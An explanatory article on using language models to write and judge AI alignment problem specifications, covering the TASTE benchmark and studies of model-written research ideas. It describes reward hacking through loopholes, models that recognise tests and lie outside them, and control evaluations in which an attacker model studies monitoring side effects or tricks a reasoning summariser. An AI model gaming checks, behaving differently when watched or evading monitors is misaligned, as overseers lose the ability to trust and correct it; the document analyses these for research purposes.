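# Using language models to draft and critique alignment problem specifications

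## What a problem specification contains and how it can fail

A problem specification is a written task with a goal, a setup, permitted means and a success criterion, precise enough that its author can give it to someone else and then accept or reject the result. Most work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, starts from much broader aims, such as making a model honest or willing to accept correction. A research agenda is also much broader than a specification. It is a set of questions that a group thinks worth working on, usually stated in prose.

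That someone else is now often a research agent, a language model with tools that plans and runs research over many steps. Agents finish tasks faster than people can write them, so researchers have begun to use language models to write the tasks too. Anthropic reported on its alignment blog in 2026 that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas and trying them out to designing tests that distinguish good results from bad ones.

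### The parts of a specification

The goal is the property or result the author wants. The setup covers the models, data and tools the researcher starts with, and the permitted means are what the researcher may do with them. The success criterion is the rule for deciding whether a piece of work has solved the problem, and the threshold is the score a solution must reach under that rule. A careful author also lists known invalid solutions, which are results that would meet the criterion but that the author already knows are worthless.

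METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, publishes a guide for people who write test tasks. *Specification*, a page in that guide, works well as a template. It has task writers describe the basic idea of the task, what it should test, the environment, the resources inside and outside it, and the prompt the agent will read. They also outline the steps a solver would take, mark the hard ones, and estimate the time and cost for a human. They say whether a person or a program will do the scoring, how long a person would need, and what the rubric is (a list of separately graded, usually weighted, requirements). Finally, they describe any human oversight the task requires.

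METR wrote all this for tests of dangerous capabilities. According to the guide's *Introduction*, it paid outsiders $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete a good task they submitted. It stopped taking submissions in November 2024. The template carries over to alignment problems with little change, except that it has no line for invalid solutions. METR covers those in its *Desiderata*, which pairs flawed tasks with repaired ones. One flawed task asks the agent to answer a yes-no question using digital forensics. The agent could guess, so the repaired version asks it to find a hidden random string of ten characters. Another flawed task asks the agent to train a classifier and submit its predictions, which the agent could write itself without training anything. In the repaired version, the scoring program runs the classifier on data that the agent never sees.

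Task specifications contained less in 2022, when Ought, the organisation that was building the research assistant Elicit, ran the Prize for Alignment Research Tasks and offered $200 to $2,000 for each task it accepted. Contributors described a context, an input, an output and any constraints, and supplied two to twenty worked examples. In one of Ought's own sample tasks, a researcher asks for a new way to make a model report what it knows about events off camera, and then asks how the idea could fail. A contributor suggested tasks in which the input is a researcher's plan and the output is an objection to it. For a plan to build a tool that explains a classifier's decisions, the sample objection was a request for an explanation of how the tool would make a catastrophe less likely.

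Ought's prize took submissions until the end of May 2022. Its tasks were short exchanges, and the worked examples showed a model what a good answer looked like. An agent that works for many hours without supervision also needs a rule for correctly judging work that nobody foresaw.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Such a rule is much harder to write for some tasks than for others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, drew in 2024. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria on which experts agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether the output is good. Spotting a bus in a photograph is also a fuzzy task, because it is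 hard to write down what makes the answer right, but people still judge it well. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and they think alignment includes many of them.

Alignment researchers cannot safely release a powerful model to find out whether it would do harm, whereas someone improving a model's coding can run it on a benchmark, change the training and run it again. Alignment researchers therefore measure a proxy, such as the model's behaviour in staged scenarios, that stands in for a property they cannot measure directly. They then have to judge how far the result carries over to the real case, and that judgement is fuzzy. Work that looks crisp also involves such judgements. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to read an unclear transcript.

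The most precisely specified problems are what people in the field call number-go-up tasks, where progress means improving a quantitative metric. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes these from two other kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In ordinary empirical science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was worth running and what its result means, but they have a good record of settling such questions. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, and they never get to see the answer. Carlsmith is hopeful about automating the first two kinds and much less sure about conceptual research.

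In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer frmsaul says the practical reason to start with number-go-up tasks is that anyone can check the output, so people can delegate them even to an AI that nobody trusts. One example is robustness to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its safety training). Leike counts several larger areas of alignment as already measurable. For other areas, he suggests in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that researchers could write a rubric, let agents optimise against it, and refine it until it is hard enough to cheat. He also reports that Anthropic worked on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 and made little progress.

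Number-go-up tasks, where the goal is to improve a metric, are easy to delegate because someone has already specified the problem. frmsaul acknowledges that humans still decide which metrics are worth maximising, and that some questions are hard to turn into such tasks, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. A researcher who asks a language model to write the specification is delegating the work that number-go-up tasks leave to people.

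### A constructed example

The example below is constructed, with made-up numbers. A team wants a more honest model and writes this:

- Goal: make the model more honest.
- Setup: 100 questions to which the model knows the answers, each inside a prompt that gives it a reason to lie. The untouched model gives 55 truthful answers, 40 lies and 5 refusals.
- Permitted means: further training or new instructions, but no training on the 100 questions.
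- Success criterion: the number of lies on the 100 questions.
- Threshold: fewer than 10.
- Known invalid solutions: none.

A problem specification can look fine and still leave unclear what counts as a lie. Suppose one of the prompts comes from a press officer who wants a statement about a product that failed its safety test, and the model writes that the product "has undergone rigorous testing". The statement is true, but readers will come away with a false belief.

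The specification doesn't answer this question. This flaw is an ambiguity, meaning that the text has two reasonable readings that lead to different work. Suppose a researcher delivers a model that gives 60 truthful answers, 6 flat lies, 29 half-truths of the press-officer kind and 5 refusals. The model passes with 6 lies if half-truths don't count as lies, but fails with 35 if they do. A researcher who counted half-truths as lies from the start would also have trained the model differently, against misleading statements as well as false ones.

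*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement made under pressure that contradicts what the model believes. The researchers wrote 1,500 examples that pressure a model to lie. They first give the model the pressuring prompt, then ask it about the same fact three times without pressure to find out what it believes. Evasive answers are a separate category, and deception by omission is out of scope. A second language model classifies the answers, treating "some people say" as no clear answer and "all scientific evidence indicates" as a commitment. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic pipeline agreed with them 86.4% of the time. Even with a written definition, the two disagreed on about one case in seven, which could easily move a model across a threshold of 10 lies in 100.

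The second and worse flaw in the constructed specification is that a model can pass by refusing every question, because it then tells no lies. This is a loophole, a way for work to meet the success criterion without achieving the aim. An AI system that scores well by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task is reward hacking.

MASK's headline honesty score has the same gap. It is one minus the share of lies, so a model that evaded every question would score a perfect 1. Ren and colleagues also publish the shares of honest, evasive and lying answers, which would show the evasion, but a team that copied only the honesty score into its success criterion would miss it.

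Ivan Bercovich (2026) reviewed tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work for agents. His rule of thumb in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* is that instructions should be complete enough that meeting them implies passing the tests. He has seen tests break this rule by checking for a particular software library that the task never asked for. The rule protects solvers who follow the instructions from failing the tests. Preventing cheating also requires that passing the tests imply having done what the task's author wanted.

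The obvious repair to the honesty task is a second requirement, that the model must also give at least 55 truthful answers, as many as before. Here is how four models fare:

| Model | Truthful | Lies | Refusals | Fewer than 10 lies | Repaired criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 55 | 40 | 5 | fails | fails |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | passes | fails |
| Refuses where it used to lie | 55 | 9 | 36 | passes | passes |
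| Recognises the test | 92 | 3 | 5 | passes | passes |

The repair rules out the model that refuses everything. The third model now refuses in 31 cases where it used to lie, but it tells the truth no more often than before. Some people would call that more honest, while others would say the model only answers less often. The author has to decide whether it counts as more honest, and probably hadn't thought about this until the repair raised the question.

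The fourth model has learned to recognize test questions, so it answers them truthfully but still lies to users outside the test. This is a wrong target, because the criterion is clear and hard to cheat but does not measure the property that matters. Reading the blanket refuser's answers reveals its problem at once. The fourth model's answers look exactly like an honest model's, so adding another threshold on the same 100 questions will not help.

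Models sometimes recognize tests, but how much this matters is less clear. While preparing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found a training dataset that made the model much more aware of being evaluated, and removed it. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that the final model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. He guesses that test awareness explains only a small part of the recent improvement in scores, though he is judging his own company's models. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts written by language models because names like "ABC Company" and "John Doe" reveal that a prompt is a test. A team that lets a model draft its 100 questions may therefore end up measuring how models behave when they recognize a test.

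Researchers can also choose the wrong target without being misled by the model under test. Many developers have reported truthfulness benchmark scores as evidence of honesty, although those benchmarks mostly measure how much a model knows. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that factual accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). A team that used accuracy to measure honesty would have seen scores rise while the models, if anything, lied more.

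### Three jobs for a model, and two questions about each

A language model can draft the problem statement, turning "make the model more honest" into a setup and a list of permitted means. It can propose the success criterion, for instance fewer than 10 lies. It can also search a finished specification for flaws, and people who audit published benchmarks now use models this way. I expect a current model to find the blanket refusal in seconds. I am less sure it would notice that the questions look like a test, because that depends on facts about the trained model that the specification doesn't include.

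The first question about any such case is whether the model saved specification work after counting the time people spent checking and repairing its output. Fixing a fluent draft can take more time than the draft saves. Bercovich calls instructions written by a language model the most common and most obvious problem he meets as a reviewer. He finds them long-winded and over-structured, and he wants authors to write by hand or edit heavily. This is one reviewer's experience with benchmark tasks rather than research problems, and he gives no count.

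The other question is whether the model's choices shaped what people studied without anyone noticing. Framing determines what counts as the problem, which measure seems natural and which solutions seem plausible. It matters most when the model supplies the criterion, because everyone who later optimises against it inherits its flaws, as Bowkis and colleagues point out for metrics that agents invent. In the honesty example, a team that accepts a draft built around counting lies will argue about half-truths and refusals, but may never ask what the model leaves out or how it behaves when it is unsure. Even if the team fixed every flaw in the draft, it could still be working on a problem it would not have chosen.

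## Drafting research proposals with a model: the pipeline behind the TASTE benchmark

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. Baig was a fellow in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Joren and Benton work at Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, write the proposals to be judged. The paper describes each step and prints the main prompts, so readers can see how much of the drafting the model did and how much work people did around it.

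These proposals fall between a research agenda and a problem specification. Each has a short problem statement, two research questions, a deliverable, and an approach in four bullet points, but it doesn't need a success threshold or a list of invalid solutions. Raters learned from their instructions that someone would flesh out the ideas and adjust their scope later. The model therefore did the early part of the specification work, and people would have to do the rest.

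### From 93 human proposals to 135 drafts

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, the safety nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to fellows in the programme. Each proposal ran to about 700 words and described a project that one or two people could do in four months with $15,000 of computing a month. The proposals covered AI control (preventing harm from a model that may be working against its developers), model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them) and scalable oversight (keeping systems honest and helpful once they are more capable than people).

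Baig and colleagues showed Opus 4.6 each proposal and asked it to work backwards to a question that might have led someone to write it. In one of these questions, a team's benchmarks show strong defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, but new attacks keep getting through in real use, and the team asks what research would help. The researchers threw out questions that were too vague, missed the reason for the original proposal, or gave away its main insight. They also wrote some questions themselves. This left 67 questions, which they later cut to 45.

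Opus 4.6 then answered each question 20 times, writing four proposals each time, for 80 drafts per question. In 15 of the 20 runs it also received summaries of relevant papers, which varied from run to run. A note above the summaries said that most work from before 2025 was probably irrelevant, and that the model should pay more attention to the papers' limitations than to their statistics.

The pipeline varied the summaries because a model repeatedly asked for drafts soon stops producing new ones. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven natural language processing topics. Only about 200 per topic remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates, even though the prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and told the model to avoid them.

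Next, Opus 4.6 graded its own drafts in mock exams, each with about ten questions and four proposals per question. The team made five shuffled versions of each exam, because a grader's marks can depend on what it reads first, and took each proposal's median mark. They kept the highest-scoring proposal from each group of four, leaving 20 per question. Baig and colleagues chose this way of combining marks because it agreed with a smaller set of human ratings they had collected earlier, but they think other ways would quite likely work better.

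They then had a model score each of the 20 proposals by how closely it resembled the most similar of the 93 human proposals. An AI agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, picked three proposals per question, aiming for high similarity scores and variety across the whole set, with human feedback on the variety. Finally, Opus 4.6 expanded each proposal to 400 to 500 words, reasoning further about the question and the approach, then compressed it to 200 to 250. It did this ten times per proposal, and a model chose the best version.

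The pipeline produced 135 proposals. Opus 4.6 had written 3,600 first drafts for the 45 surviving questions alone, so about one in 27 of those drafts made it into the final set.

### One question and its proposal

One of the 45 questions is about control evaluations, in which a model plays an attacker and a monitoring system tries to catch it. A model that was really scheming would look for weaknesses in the monitoring that the evaluation's ready-made attacks don't test. The question is what research could help people anticipate attacks they haven't designed tests for.

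Opus 4.6's proposal narrows this down. Evaluators usually give the attacker a written description of the monitoring system, but a model working inside the system would also detect side effects, such as delays. The proposed experiment compares an attacker that has only the written description, one that also has records of its own earlier sessions, and one that has the system's exact settings. It would measure how much the extra information helps the attackers and list the side effects worth hiding.

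Parts of the proposal are as precise as a good specification. For example, if even the attacker with the exact settings does no better, the side effects don't matter in this setup, which answers the project's question. The proposal includes a three-week estimate for the main engineering job. It also describes the hardest part, which is that a real schemer would gather its evidence bit by bit, while the experiment provides a batch of records all at once. To check whether this matters, the plan includes a version in which the model works inside the system before it attacks.

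However, the draft gives no threshold for how big a gap would justify changing the monitoring. The person who asked the question also wanted to anticipate unknown attacks, but the project would measure only how much one kind of information helps an attacker. That may be a sensible first step, but a team that took up the draft would be replacing a broad problem with a narrow one, and could easily do so without discussing whether it was the right one.

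### Where people steered the drafts

The pipeline used the human proposals at four points. Most of the questions came from them, and Opus 4.6 was given summaries of two of them as examples whenever it brainstormed. The grader was given them as examples of what earns a top score, and similarity was measured against them. To keep the model from simply copying, Baig and colleagues made sure that neither of its two examples was on the question it was answering.

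The pipeline selected proposals largely by their similarity to human proposals. A proposal scored 5 if an experienced mentor would call it the same project as one of the human proposals, and 1 if it belonged to a different area of AI safety. The team judged that selecting for similarity made the proposals better but less novel compared with the human work. They accepted this because they wanted a benchmark of high-quality model output. The tradeoff looks worse for anyone who wants new projects. Most of the questions came from human proposals, so a draft could score well by reconstructing the original project. The team also points out that other users may not have good human proposals to compare against.

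The main prompt asks for ideas at the level of Anthropic's alignment blog. It tells the model to start from what it would take for very powerful AI to go well, work back to the problems that need solving now, and not value novelty for its own sake. It sets the computing budget at $10,000 a month, although the programme allowed $15,000. It also warns against bad habits such as glossing over the hardest step or inventing categories to organise ideas, which it calls "the most common and most damaging LLM proposal habit". The prompts also list words to avoid, including "systematic" and "taxonomy", because they make the writing sound like a model's.

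Four exclusions settled some matters before the model wrote anything. It was not to propose:

- mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of a model's internal computations, beyond probes (simple classifiers that read information off a model's internal activity);
- anything related to collusion, where AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them;
- anything that would not be useful to Anthropic;
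- anything that the company's cybersecurity team should just handle.

The brainstorming prompt explains that another team handles interpretability but gives no reason for leaving out collusion. These may all be sensible choices for one company's programme. But someone who read only the 135 proposals could think the model left out collusion projects because it considered them less important.

Baig and colleagues developed these prompts through a longer process of reading proposals and adjusting the wording, and they based the grader's criteria on sessions in which experienced researchers graded proposals together. Much of the drafts' content therefore came from experienced people, who supplied the examples, standards and warnings. Baig and colleagues don't report how long this work took.

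### How researchers rated the drafts

Ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated the proposals. Baig and colleagues recruited them from MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety, and Constellation, an independent research centre. Four people rated the three proposals for each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The scale compared each proposal with what a typical model or a human researcher would produce:

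| Overall score | Meaning on the scale | Number of scores | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Typical idea from a language model | 145 | 14% |
| 2 | Surprisingly good for a model, weak for a human | 379 | 35% |
| 3 | Something a research fellow might pitch over lunch | 397 | 37% |
| 4 | A research fellow on a good day | 130 | 12% |
| 5 | A full-time, experienced alignment researcher | 20 | 2% |

The 1,071 scores are about twice as many as four raters would give 135 proposals, so they seem to include each rater's scores from before and after the discussion. Roughly half are at the level of a research fellow or better. Only one in seven is a 4 or a 5, even though the pipeline had already discarded 26 of every 27 drafts.

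The raters knew they were reading a model's ideas, and the bottom of their scale was labelled as typical model output. This could have made them harsher, or more generous to drafts that beat low expectations. They also saw no human proposals, so nobody knows how the 93 originals would have scored. Individual scores were noisy too, as raters working alone agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

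Baig and colleagues tried direct comparisons. In one, researchers chose between paraphrased human proposals and pipeline proposals. In another, they chose between pipeline proposals and proposals that Opus 4.6 wrote without the scaffold (the prompts, added context and selection steps). Each side won about half the time in both comparisons.

This result could mean that the model's proposals matched human ones and that the scaffold added nothing. It could equally mean that the raters couldn't tell good proposals from bad ones, since they agreed with each other only about half the time. They didn't discuss their choices or report how confident they were. Baig and colleagues had also forced the proposals into a similar style, which they suspect helped the model by limiting what kinds of ideas could fit. They think the results are mostly noise, so there is no good evidence that the pipeline writes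 better proposals than a plain prompt does.

### Two proposals in a real selection meeting

In December 2025 the team also tested two model-written proposals by submitting them to the first round of selection for the Fellows Program's January 2026 cohort. The two competed with proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and the people choosing didn't know that a model had written any of them.

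Both came from a scaffold that predates the one behind TASTE. That earlier scaffold produced 40 proposals on AI control. One member of the team read all 40 and showed three to the other two members, who chose the final pair. The team then reformatted the pair to look like the others and made small style changes.

The proposal that finished last was about chain-of-thought faithfulness, which is whether a model's written reasoning reflects what actually led to its answer. It aimed to find changes to the format of the reasoning that make it more faithful without retraining the model. The plan was to sort possible changes into four categories, test them on existing benchmarks and check whether they work better in combination. Success meant finding several changes with "meaningful" improvement, but the proposal doesn't define "meaningful". The later TASTE prompt warns against inventing categories,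 although Baig and colleagues don't say whether this result prompted the warning.

The other proposal came 37th out of 74. It would study monitoring systems in which one model summarises another's reasoning so that people can oversee it at scale, and test whether the monitored model can get the summariser to miss something worrying. The proposal the model wrote had a real weakness, because if the attacks failed, nobody would know whether the monitoring was robust or the attacks were poor.

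Nobody at the meeting noticed that either proposal came from a model. The trial's one example is enough to show that a model, with people choosing from its output, could already produce a proposal that experienced researchers placed in the middle of a real set of candidates.

The trial doesn't show how often this happens. The team judged the two proposals the best of 40, so a typical draft would presumably have done worse. With only two entries, one ranked last and the other in the middle, the results could easily have been different. The trial also can't show whether the 37th proposal would have made a good project. Nobody noticed the model's work, but the selectors had no reason to look for it, and the team had edited the proposals to fit in. Si and colleagues found in 2024 that once a model had rewritten every idea in the same style, experts did no better than chance (50%) at telling human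 ideas from AI ones.

Based on the trial, the scores of their best drafts and other feedback, Baig and colleagues think that a one-off prompting effort followed by human selection can produce proposals that researchers, given up to 30 minutes to review them, find comparable to human ones. They attribute this partly to the limits of quick review and partly to models' ability to write good proposals.

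### What happened when researchers carried out model-written ideas

Baig and colleagues do not report trying to carry out any of the 135 proposals. The best evidence on what happens when people carry out a model's ideas comes from NLP and involves a much older model.

In a 2024 study, Si and colleagues recruited 49 NLP researchers to write one idea each on topics such as bias, factuality and safety, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ideas on the same topics. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting a model, since people could test those in a few months without much computing. Then 79 experts reviewed the ideas without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the model's ideas as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the human ideas. The model's ideas also scored slightly higher overall, at 4.85 against 4.68, but that difference was not significant.

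There are reasons to doubt that the comparison was fair. Of the 49 human writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their submission at around the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also valued novelty far more than feasibility, as their overall scores had a correlation of 0.73 with their novelty scores but only 0.10 with their feasibility scores.

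The follow-up put the ideas to the test. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers either a human idea or a model's idea and gave them three months to carry it out. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the core method. They spent 103 hours each on average and wrote a short paper, and a new group of reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of 10:

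| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The human ideas kept their scores on everything except overall quality, while the model's ideas lost between one and two points on every measure. The model's ideas ended up scoring below the human ones, but with 19 human projects and 24 from the model, this difference isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. The difference in how far the scores fell is significant on all four measures. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers overrated the model's ideas on paper, but only weak evidence that those ideas were worse than the human ones.

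Part of the explanation is that reviewers tend to assume an idea will work when they read it without results. Several wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments succeeded. Once the experiments had been run, reviewers paid attention to results, missing baselines and cost. Scores before execution only weakly predicted scores afterwards, and for the model's ideas, excitement scores before and after execution were moderately negatively correlated.

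The model was also worse than people at specifying work that its readers could do. It often proposed large studies in which experts or native speakers would judge the outputs. In six projects the researchers replaced the human judges with automatic scoring to save time and money, a change that none of the human ideas needed. One of the model's ideas had impressed a reviewer because it would use native speakers. After the switch to an automatic judge, a reviewer complained that it was hard to tell whether the outputs had really improved. In problem-specification terms, the model had written a success criterion that required more than the permitted means, and the substitute was a weaker proxy. These six projects don't explain the overall result, though, because the scores of the model's ideas still fell further than those of the human ideas when Si and colleagues excluded the six.

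Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, and models have improved a lot since. Only six of the 43 projects were about safety. For both reasons, ideas from Opus 4.6 might not lose as much. The finding about reviewers probably still applies, because it concerns people reading short proposals, which is also how the TASTE scores were produced.

More recent work compares models' ideas with what researchers went on to do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models the literature as it stood in 2025, has them write proposals, and scores the proposals by how closely they match the papers that the same research communities published in 2026. Across six models, four research areas and more than 90,000 proposals, the models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. In blind reviews, experts rated the proposals below the real papers, with the smallest gap in presentation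 and the largest in expected success. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also compares the whole spread of a model's ideas with the ideas in papers written by people.

The TASTE pipeline's similarity score, like any benchmark that rewards matching human work, can't give credit for a good idea that nobody else had. But in the expert reviews in *IdeaTaste*, the proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so for these models unusual ideas were mostly weak ones. That supports Baig and colleagues' decision to use similarity as a rough guide to quality. However, published papers are mostly projects that worked, which gives them an advantage on expected success over any untested proposal, including a human one.

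### Did the model save anyone time?

Neither Baig and colleagues nor Si and colleagues measured how many hours a model saves someone writing a proposal, but their studies contain some of the numbers needed for that measurement.

The 49 researchers in the 2024 study took 5.5 hours on average to write an idea of about 900 words, ranging from 2 to 15 hours. By contrast, TASTE raters had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals alone, or six minutes each, and another 60 minutes to discuss them. About one score in seven was a 4 or a 5, so a person would need to read around seven drafts to find one they rated that highly. That takes about 40 minutes alone, or 70 minutes with the discussion. Even with two more hours to repair the draft, they would finish well ahead of someone starting from nothing.

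This estimate is too favorable to the model. It leaves out the time people spent on the scaffold, which could be large, though a team would only have to spend it once. It also leaves out the 93 human proposals the pipeline relied on, which would have taken more than 500 hours to write at 5.5 hours each, though the writers may well have worked faster or slower. Six minutes of reading doesn't reliably identify a good proposal, as the 53% agreement between raters shows. The full TASTE procedure used four raters and a discussion for each question, which comes to about 90 hours of researchers' time for 135 proposals, or 40 minutes for each one, good or bad.

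The bigger problem is that writing the proposal takes only a small share of a project's time. Researchers in the execution study spent about 19 times as long carrying out an idea as the writers spent coming up with one. A Fellows Program project takes two people four months. If a team saves five hours on drafting but picks a slightly worse project, it loses far more time than it saved. If a model lets the team choose from 20 decent proposals instead of three, the team could gain a lot, but only if someone can tell which of the 20 is best.

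## Can models tell a good proposal from a weak one?

TASTE tests whether models can also pick out the best draft. A model reads two of the proposals that Opus 4.6 wrote and predicts which one an experienced safety researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues built the test from the ratings that the ten researchers gave the 135 proposals after discussing them in pairs.

### From ratings to 92 pairs

Raters also reported weak, medium or strong confidence in their judgement of each question's three proposals. Baig and colleagues took every pair of proposals that the same researcher had scored, including proposals for different questions. They kept a pair only if the researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart on the five-point scale. They treated the researcher's preference as the correct answer.

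This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. After the team capped each proposal at ten appearances, 92 pairs covering 50 proposals remained. The two proposals answer different questions in 74 of these pairs and the same question in the other 18.

The filters matter because the raw ratings were close to noise. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, where guessing would give 50%:

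| Researcher's confidence | Rating alone | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion made the researchers agree more only on strongly confident judgements, about a fifth of the comparisons, and not overall. Averaging the two partners' solo scores didn't help (57%), so the gain came from more than pooling their scores. Part of the gain may come from people learning when to be less sure, since they could revise their confidence as well as their scores.

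### Where the 77% comes from

Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would get 77% of the 92 pairs right. They used a simulation because the two proposals in a pair often had different raters, and there was no single outsider whose preference the team could check.

Suppose, with made-up scores, that the researcher who set the answer gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2. For each proposal, the simulation randomly picks one of the two raters who did not discuss it with that researcher. If those raters gave A a 4 and a 2, and B a 3 and a 1, A wins three of the four possible draws, and B wins only when its 3 is drawn against A's 2. The simulation discards ties. For pairs that answer the same question, the team could skip the sampling and use the other raters' own preferences.

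Estimated human agreement was 77.4% over 85 pairs, after seven ties. Baig and colleagues think this is slightly too low, because two people may use the scale differently. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one outside rater had scored both proposals. The estimate also depends on which pairs the cap removed. Different random removals gave estimates from 70% to 82%, and agreement was about 70% on the 52 pairs that don't involve the four most common proposals.

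Most of the labels also come from two researchers, who supplied 38 and 27 of the 92. Four of the ten raters supplied none. On questions where the most frequent labeller was strongly confident after discussion, other researchers agreed with that person's preferences 62% of the time, compared with 59% for all of that person's solo judgements. A model with a high score on TASTE would mostly be good at predicting the judgements of two people, though others mostly agree with those two when the score gap is large.

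### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026, at the highest reasoning setting they could run. Each model read the rubric the raters used and estimated the probability that the researcher preferred the first proposal. The team averaged these probabilities over both orders of the proposals and over prompts with and without the original question.

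Scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and averaged 52%. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% around 95% of the time, so Fable 5 is only just above chance. It was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, there would have been at least a one in three chance of one reaching 60%.

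Better evidence for Fable 5 is that it improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum. It also improved, from 46% to 58%, when the team had models score one proposal at a time, which is harder. No other model improved in both versions of the test.

Small changes to the setup moved scores as much as changing the model. Without the rubric, Fable 5 scored 46%. Opus 5 scored 51% when it had to predict the researcher's opinion and 62% when it had to give its own. With the rubric and examples of past ratings, Kimi K3 reached 66% while Opus 5 dropped to 41%. Some models used the examples to build crude profiles of the raters. In one justification, a model described a researcher as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3" and then reasoned from the topics that person had liked before.

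Opus 4.6, which wrote the proposals and picked its own best drafts along the way, scored 45%. Its picks may still have been useful, since throwing out bad drafts is probably easier than ranking the ones that survive, and the raters only saw the survivors. But this score gives no reason to trust the model's choice among the last few drafts.

A reader of the team's LessWrong post objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements but the models couldn't. A team member agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. He also argued that a good reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking than from a staged discussion, but nobody has tried such a discussion.

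### Order, and too much attention to the question

Some models change their answer when the two proposals swap places. Swapping them moved Qwen3.7-Max's probability by 25 percentage points on average. Much of that was general instability, since repeating the question in the same order moved it by 16. Fable 5's probability moved by about 4 points in both cases. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.46), even though the scores average over both orders.

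Averaging results over both orders also hides the effect of order from anyone who reads only the final score. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of 502 questions about research and engineering choices, instead counts an answer as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders. A team that asks a model to compare its drafts only once, in whatever order they happen to be, has no protection against this effect.

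The models' other failure, which is more relevant to anyone choosing between drafts, was to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly. They did this even though they had the same rubric as the raters, which stated that every proposal answered its question well enough and that raters should judge the ideas themselves. Fable 5, used as a classifier, labelled 42% of the models' justifications as resting on directness when both proposals answered the same question, and 5% when they answered different questions.

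Baig and colleagues then looked at what happened without the question, which gave these accuracies for five models:

| Model | 74 pairs, different questions: shown | 74 pairs: hidden | 18 pairs, same question: shown | 18 pairs: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 69% | 61% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 66% | 65% | 33% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 | 59% | 61% | 33% | 44% |
| Opus 5 | 52% | 59% | 22% | 39% |
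| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 49% | 28% | 50% |

On the 18 pairs that answer the same question, hiding the question raised the five models' average accuracy by 17 points, but only from 29%, well below chance, to 47%, about chance. Other researchers agreed with the labels on 82% of these pairs. The sample is tiny, but almost all 19 models scored around or below chance on it when the question was visible.

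A team that asks a model to write several drafts on one problem and then pick the best is in this situation. The 69% that Fable 5 reached on pairs from different questions would matter more to someone sorting proposals on different problems.

The models' preference isn't obviously bad, though. The proposal on anticipating attacks, discussed in the previous section, replaced a broad question with a narrow one. A judge that cared about answering the question might have objected, but the raters had instructions to ignore how well a proposal fit the question. That instruction would be a mistake for a problem specification, where the author wants a particular aim met.

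Baig and colleagues also had models compare the proposals on importance and on novelty. The models' importance judgments correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.75 for Fable 5) but only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.23). Their novelty scores correlated with the researchers' labels at between 0.36 and 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own choices. So the models' novelty judgments partly predicted what the researchers preferred, but the models mostly did not use them when choosing.

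### Why the researchers disagreed

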